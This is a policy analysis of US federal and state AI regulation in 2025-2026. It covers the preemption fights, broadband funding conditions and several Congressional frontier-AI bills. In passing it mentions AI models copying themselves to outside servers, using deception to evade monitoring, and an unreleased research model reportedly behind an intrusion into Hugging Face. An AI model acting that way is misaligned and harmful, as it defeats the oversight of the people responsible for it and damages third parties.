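The FTC's proposal fits a wider federal move away from disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules (Executive Order 14281). In September the EEOC, the federal job-discrimination agency, told its staff to close pending complaints based on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive its funding.

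None of this repealed the disparate-impact provisions that Congress added to Title VII in 1991. Rejected applicants can still sue, and private plaintiffs are pursuing the case against Workday without the EEOC. But applicants have lost the help of an agency that could demand an employer's records before a lawsuit began, and so find a pattern that no single applicant can see.

The EEOC's retreat therefore makes state and city duties more important. A published bias audit can give an applicant some of the evidence that a federal investigation might have uncovered, and state attorneys general can still investigate under their own laws. An employer that stopped testing its tools because of the EEOC's retreat would still be exposed to applicants' claims and state investigations.

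### The threat to broadband money

Federal grants give the administration influence even if its legal theories fail. In 2021 Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays states to extend internet service. About $21 billion of that money is not needed for the construction already planned. Under the order, the Commerce Department must deny this money to states with laws on its list, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

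The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the department that runs BEAD, has repeatedly postponed the decision. On 6 March 2026 it delayed guidance on which states might be ineligible, saying it needed more time to review comments (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). On 30 June its head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance that summer (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). A notice on 3 September covered only a new round of construction for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. At the end of that month, states were still waiting to learn how they could use the rest of the money (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

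The answer may not come until well into 2027, because NTIA first wants to know the cost of the new round. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) lists up to 97 days for settling which locations qualify, 90 for bidding and 90 for federal review. If the process began with the notice, those 277 days would end in early June 2027. One outside estimate of the cost is $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave the administration roughly $12 billion to $15 billion to bargain with.

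Withholding that money because of a state's AI law would invite a lawsuit. The Supreme Court lets Congress attach conditions to grants only if it states them clearly and they relate to the grant's purpose. Congress did not mention AI laws when it created BEAD. Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays* reports that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the programme, told NTIA that executive orders "do not supersede federal law". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has promised senators that he will not rescind the funds, but that promise may not stop him from attaching conditions to them.

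The order tries to establish the missing connection by requiring NTIA to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects. NTIA already makes states agree not to enforce net-neutrality or broadband price rules against companies in the programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners*. But those rules regulate internet providers directly, and it is much harder to see how a hospital's bias audit or a developer's shutdown plan could interfere with broadband projects.

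The order also directs every agency to determine whether it can attach similar conditions to its discretionary grants. A state that already has a conflicting AI law could sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it receives the grant. Colorado, for example, might keep its new law while its attorney general agrees not to enforce it during a three-year grant. Since only the attorney general can enforce the law's notice and documentation duties, companies could then disregard them at little risk.

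### The effect on state legislatures

The campaign's clearest success was in Tennessee. Senator Ken Yager, a Republican, sponsored SB 2171, which would have regulated large frontier models and companion chatbots. On 24 March 2026, he told a Senate committee that the bill protected children. Two weeks later, he supported an amendment that removed all the frontier rules. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* attributes the change to intervention by the White House, which let the chatbot provisions proceed.

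In Missouri, a broad AI liability bill met resistance because the state might lose $900 million in broadband funding. NTIA had not yet set any AI-related condition, and a court might have blocked one. But a legislator who saw even a 10% chance of losing the money could reasonably have counted that risk as a $90 million cost of the bill. The delay may have helped the administration, since a state cannot challenge a condition that does not yet exist.

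MultiState also lists frontier bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah that stalled or changed after federal pressure. Bills fail for many reasons, so Yager's sudden reversal is better evidence that federal pressure worked than this list is. Republicans lead all five states, and Republican legislators had more reason than Democrats to avoid a fight with Trump.

States led by Democrats mostly kept regulating AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order, and Illinois enacted its own frontier law the following July. Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers in states with leading AI laws criticised the legislative framework the White House published in March. In December the technology trade association CCIA reported that state regulation had expanded during the year and found bipartisan interest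 in it (Jones, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, 2026).

States retreated on bias requirements, but the order was probably only part of the reason. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that lawmakers turned to narrower bills partly because governors had considered the earlier ones too hard on the industry. Colorado first postponed its law in August 2025, four months before the order. According to the law firm Cooley, a working group's draft from March 2026 dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination a month before the Justice Department went to court. Federal pressure may have helped that draft pass, but Colorado's governor and technology companies had wanted changes since 2024.

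The campaign has so far done more to prevent new duties for frontier developers than to remove existing ones. Developers avoided separate frontier rules in Tennessee, but they must still follow California's law and prepare for New York's and Illinois's.

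## June to December 2026: bills in Congress and what each would do to state duties

Congress can override state AI laws by statute, which the president's December 2025 order could not do. The most detailed proposal to do so is the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026 that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. By December the main bills had moved away from this approach, and the three newest would all leave stronger state laws in place. None of these proposals has become law.

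In March, the White House released a framework for a federal law that would displace state AI rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has drafted a broad bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists among the attempts at a national framework. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, preferred to carry out the White House's plan through several bills, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. He wrote the Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

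### What the Great American AI Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page draft on 4 June. Much of it copies California's SB 53, including the duties to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would run the scheme. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, which now receives $15 million.

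The audits would be more demanding than any state's. A large developer would need one within a year of enactment and every six months after that, carried out by an independent verification organisation licensed by CAISI. Illinois's annual auditor will mainly check compliance, but the federal auditor would also judge whether the developer's precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate, and could report it as a weakness if the developer had no way to stop a model.

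In *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis from the research group LawAI, Bullock (2026) points out that the draft does not clearly require a developer to act on a bad audit report, although CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or withholding records. Trahan's office has signalled that it may close this gap. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* also describes immunity for auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they have audited, so the threat of losing a licence would have to be their main incentive to be careful.

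Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California sets the same deadlines but defines an incident differently. As Future of Privacy Forum reads the draft, its definition does not require actual harm, so a developer might have to report a model that copied itself to an outside server even if staff deleted the copy before anyone was hurt. However, the draft's definition leaves out a model's use of deception to evade monitoring, which the state laws include.

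Fines under the federal draft could reach $1 million a day. A developer that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, whereas California might treat the same failure as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million. The Future of Privacy Forum still thinks the draft may be more lenient, because states could count several violations on the same day. The draft would also exempt companies with revenue of $50 million or less. A start-up with $30 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold must report incidents in California but would not have to under the federal draft.

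The official summary lists no bias-audit duty, no duty to maintain a shutdown capability, and no shutdown authority for any official, although federal and state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction. The consumer group Public Citizen complained that the draft does nothing about algorithmic discrimination, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*.

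### What the preemption clause would bar

The draft would stop states and cities from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Its definitions narrow that phrase considerably. A model is the set of weights a developer obtains through training. Development means what the developer does with the model before deployment, including setting training goals, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Deploying a model means making it available "for use, copying, or combination with other software".

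The clause has three main exceptions. States could keep generally applicable laws, such as civil rights and labour laws. People could still bring common-law claims, including for product liability. States could also regulate anything that happens "upon or after the deployment" of a model, including the sale and use of products built on it.

In the hiring example, the frontier developer's training of the language model is development. The vendor's scoring tool is a product that incorporates the model, and the hospital group's choice of a cut-off is use. But a state rule on how the vendor may fine-tune the model could be preempted, because the definition of development includes fine-tuning.

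Lawyers disagree about the word "specifically". Bullock finds no existing preemption law that uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts have no direct precedent. He considers the phrase narrower than "relating to", used in some federal statutes, but broad enough that courts would look at what a state law does as well as what it is called. He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court held that the sales ban in effect regulated them. By the same logic, a state could not avoid the AI clause by banning the release of models because of how they were trained.

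Out of Control's newsletter reply, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, argues that Bullock overlooks the word "model". Very few companies train models, but many build products with them, and most state AI laws regulate the products. A chatbot company can usually comply with a child-safety law by changing its filters, account settings or instructions, without retraining a model.

The newsletter's reading fits the definitions better. Bullock's concern still applies to a rule that a company could realistically satisfy only by retraining a model. He also acknowledges that the precedents he cites involve federal statutes with broader language than the AI draft.

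### Four state duties under the clause

| State duty | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a shutdown capability | California's vetoed SB 1047 | Displaced for training; arguable for models in use |
| Publishing a safety framework | SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Displaced, with a similar federal duty in its place |
| Auditing a hiring tool for bias | New York City's Local Law 144 | Survives |
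| Documenting a tool's risks of discrimination | Colorado's SB 26-189 | Survives for most vendors; disputed for frontier developers |

SB 1047's duty to have shutdown controls before training regulates development on almost any reading, and the draft would bar it. A duty to be able to withdraw a model from customers is different because the withdrawal happens after deployment. The controls for this are also mainly in servers and account systems, so a developer can build them without changing how it trains the model. A state that wanted to keep a shutdown duty would therefore limit it to models in use and would not make the controls a condition of release, since the decision to release a model counts as development.

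Models that a company uses only internally are harder to classify. If "deployment" means release to outsiders, everything OpenAI did with the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was development, and no state could require a way to shut down such a model. But the draft's rules refer to internal deployment, which would help a state argue that its shutdown duty could cover such a model once staff began using it.

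The same distinction would apply to the powers in California's AB 1. The draft would block the power to suspend training and probably the power to suspend release, but it would be less likely to block the power to suspend a model already in use.

A safety framework covers risk assessment and the decision to release a model, which is close to the draft's definition of development. Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concludes only that the draft "could" preempt them. A state might, for instance, try to save its incident-reporting rule for deployed models.

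Developers would owe a similar duty to the federal government, and state attorneys general could help enforce it, which would limit what the public loses from this displacement. A state would also lose the power to require shutdown controls over training, but developers would have no federal duty to build those controls.

New York City's bias-audit requirement falls well outside the clause because it regulates an employer's use of a finished tool. The hospital group would have to commission the same audit whether or not the draft became law.

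Colorado's documentation duty is the one for which preemption is hardest to predict. Bullock believes the draft would "almost certainly" preempt SB 26-189. Out of Control calls that almost certainly wrong, because the Colorado law mainly regulates decision-making tools, but accepts that some companies supplying models as components might escape the state's rules.

A list of affected laws from Trahan's office gives some support to each side. According to the list, the draft would preserve laws on the use of AI and on civil rights, which suggests that the hiring vendor would still have to give the hospital group instructions and a description of the tool's known risks. But the list also says the draft would preempt AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Colorado has a similar requirement that covered developers describe categories of data,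 so a frontier developer could argue that it no longer had to provide that part of its documents, even if it still had to explain how customers should use the model.

The draft would leave Colorado's ordinary discrimination law in place. But a rejected applicant who sued might find it harder to show where the problem began, because the frontier developer would provide less documentation.

### SB 53's choice to follow a federal rule

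SB 53 lets developers avoid duplicate reporting without federal preemption by following federal reporting rules that California's Office of Emergency Services has designated. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal document does not have to require any report to California.

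A developer that wants to use a designated federal rule tells the office. After that, complying with the federal rule satisfies the state's reporting duty, and breaking the federal rule violates SB 53. The developer can later reverse its choice. If the federal rule no longer meets the conditions, the office must withdraw the designation.

Under preemption, Congress decides for every state and developer whether federal rules replace state duties, and California cannot reverse that decision if federal enforcement turns out to be weak. SB 53 lets the state and the developer decide whether a federal rule can replace California's incident-reporting duty. A developer that reports under the federal rule must still publish a safety framework in California, so SB 53 gives up much less of state law than preemption would.

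If Congress enacted the Great American AI Act's reporting rules without the preemption clause, the deadlines would match California's, but the federal definition of an incident would omit deception aimed at evading monitoring. The Office of Emergency Services could therefore reasonably decide that the rules were not equivalent. Congress could solve that by adding this kind of deception to the definition. Guidance documents also qualify, so CAISI could issue one for California to designate without a new act of Congress.

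### From development to catastrophic risk

Democrats and safety groups strongly opposed the draft's preemption clause. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

On 23 July, the sponsors introduced the June draft's safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards with requirements that increase with the developer's size. According to the website Capitol Releases, the new bill would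 preempt state law only on the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework addressed. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill.

This change would have made Colorado's documentation rule much safer than under the June draft, because that rule concerns discrimination, but it might have left a shutdown duty less safe. Under the June draft, whether a state rule survived depended on when it applied, which gave states an argument for keeping a shutdown requirement for deployed models. Under the July bill, it depended on what risk the rule addressed, and the main reason for a shutdown duty is catastrophic risk, whether the model is in training or in use. A state's best reply would have been that the federal framework did not address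 shutdown.

| Proposal | State laws it would bar | State shutdown duty | Employer's bias audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 2025 | Most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, for ten years | Barred | Barred |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Barred for training; arguable for models in use | Allowed |
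| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on the catastrophic risks that the bill addresses | At risk at every stage | Allowed |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act, late 2026 | No stronger state laws | Allowed | Allowed |

The moratorium in the top row was part of a budget bill. Its supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That vote helps explain why every later clause in the table is narrower.

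### The three bills of late 2026

By 17 September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Members then proposed stronger bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

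| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | No binding safety standards, but a power to block dangerous models | Government approval before release | Government safety standards and a power to block release |
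| Shutdown authority | No separate emergency order reported | No separate emergency order reported | Emergency orders to halt a model |
| Bias-audit duty | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Under MONITOR, the government could have blocked Anthropic from releasing Fable 5. To shut the model down once it was on sale, officials would have needed a separate power to withdraw approval or order a stop. Requiring approval before release also does little about a model that its developer never plans to release.

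The SAFE AI Act goes further on both points. Its evaluators would test a model before internal use as well as before release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The Secretary of Commerce would make that decision, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The emergency power appears to depend on present danger, so the government might not have to wait for an incident.

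The bill would not necessarily require a developer to build controls for obeying such an order quickly. But CAISI could require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI might use the oversight requirement to demand working shutdown controls, though an explicit duty would be harder for a company to challenge.

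The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face, for example, could benefit from this provision. It is less clear whether a rejected job applicant could use it, because the vendor and the hospital group intended the model to score her, and only the bias was unintended.

Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power would start almost immediately. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, most duties would begin around 1 September 2028. Leaving state laws in place matters during the 18-month gap, when even Illinois's first audits could begin.

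Even a federal law that sets only a minimum standard can displace some state action. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a federal car-safety standard blocked a state lawsuit because the suit conflicted with the standard's purpose, even though Congress had included a clause preserving such suits. If the federal government approved a model under MONITOR and California then suspended it over the same risk, the developer could argue that the suspension conflicted with the approval. Congress could weaken that argument by stating that federal approval is a minimum condition and gives no right to keep a model in service.

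### The case for a ceiling

Supporters of a federal ceiling on state AI rules want one standard for models sold nationwide. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* presents their argument that consistent national standards support innovation and reduce fragmentation. A developer trains a model once, so a state that objects to the training can in effect impose its choice on the whole country.

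That burden is small for now because the three state frontier laws are so similar. It would grow if states adopted conflicting shutdown conditions, or if several copied AB 1 and gave their own agencies power over training.

Bullock argues for federal action on different grounds. He says states lack the staff and expertise to supervise frontier developers. Companies will pay their own auditors in Illinois, and he expects the auditors to compete by being undemanding. California cannot make a company publish more than a minimal framework, and he cites xAI's as an example. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for both audits and frameworks. This is a good reason to pass a federal law, but not a reason to make states stop regulating once it passes.

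The best argument for preemption in the June draft was political. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan did so in return for audits and reporting duties. When her revised bill left stronger state laws in place, Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor, though the two were still talking. Weaker preemption may therefore lose Republican votes. One exception is Celeste Maloy of Utah, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, who praised that bill for leaving room for her state's own safeguards.

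Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling. Trahan's office answered this kind of objection by pointing to the three-year limit, which would force Congress to revisit the subject. Bullock is not reassured, because he most wants to protect the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as models become more capable, and a three-year bar would cover almost exactly that period.

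### The case for a floor

On 16 September a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders for binding federal standards, compulsory independent audits and "a strong floor". In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition argued that the summer's incidents showed the limits of voluntary transparency. It also asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

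Three states have passed frontier AI laws while Congress has passed none, and states can still act if a federal regulator loses interest or funding. A federal minimum that states can exceed lets Congress adopt the state rules that work without having to predict every problem.

The strictest state can in effect set the rule for everyone. This is a minor problem for bias audits, which a city can limit to local jobs, but a serious one for a nationwide shutdown order.

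Congress could treat each duty differently. It could let states require developers to build and test shutdown controls, but reserve nationwide shutdown orders to a federal official and a federal court. It could leave bias audits to states and cities, which already regulate employment. None of the bills divides the duties this way. The June draft came closest to the reverse, because it would have blocked state rules on preparing to stop training but left room for a state order against a deployed model.

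### OpenAI's "reverse federalism" and Anthropic's draft

OpenAI has promoted what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states would pass matching laws and Congress would later turn the common version into a national standard. In 2025 the company had instead asked the federal government for preemption. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*, that request would probably raise disputes over whether to cover models, applications or users.

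The approach has partly worked, since the three state frontier laws largely match and the June draft would have made their main duties federal law. CSIS also sees a consensus emerging, in the states and abroad, around published safety frameworks. A national rule based on laws that developers already follow would be easy to adopt, and legislators would have some experience of how it works.

A standard built from what several states have agreed on will leave out shutdown duties and discrimination, on which they have not agreed. If Congress adopted that standard as a ceiling, states could not add rules on either subject. If Congress adopted it as a floor, they still could, so it would do little harm.

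OpenAI has also published a blueprint for federal rules, with evaluations, audits and a gate tied to government purchasing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated critique, warns that the gate would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to assess every frontier release. It also questions the plan to build a private assessment industry from nothing, since government assessments might be faster and more independent with only about five frontier laboratories to cover. The blueprint's backstop is legal liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption for companies, but OpenAI states this as a principle and leaves the legal standard to others.

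Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. He also fears that passing a weak law would use up Congress's willingness to act. The draft fits poorly with Anthropic's support for Illinois's audits. But after the June order against Fable, the company has an understandable interest in replacing improvised federal action with a defined procedure.

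Hashim's objection applies to any company's draft. A legal limit on when officials may block a model protects developers from arbitrary orders, but it also protects a developer that is wrong about its own model's safety. The important details are how quickly officials can act and who has to prove the danger. A general promise to support federal regulation does not specify either.

### Prospects in the new Congress

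These bills, like the AI Kill Switch Act, will lapse if they have not passed when the new Congress begins in January. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control that Congress, which should help supporters of a floor. Trump could still veto a bill, and in June Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

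The administration has since become more demanding. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. Developers may therefore face federal audits before Congress votes on requiring them. A White House instruction would not override Illinois's audit requirement, however, so a developer could have to pay for both audits unless the two governments agreed to accept the same report.
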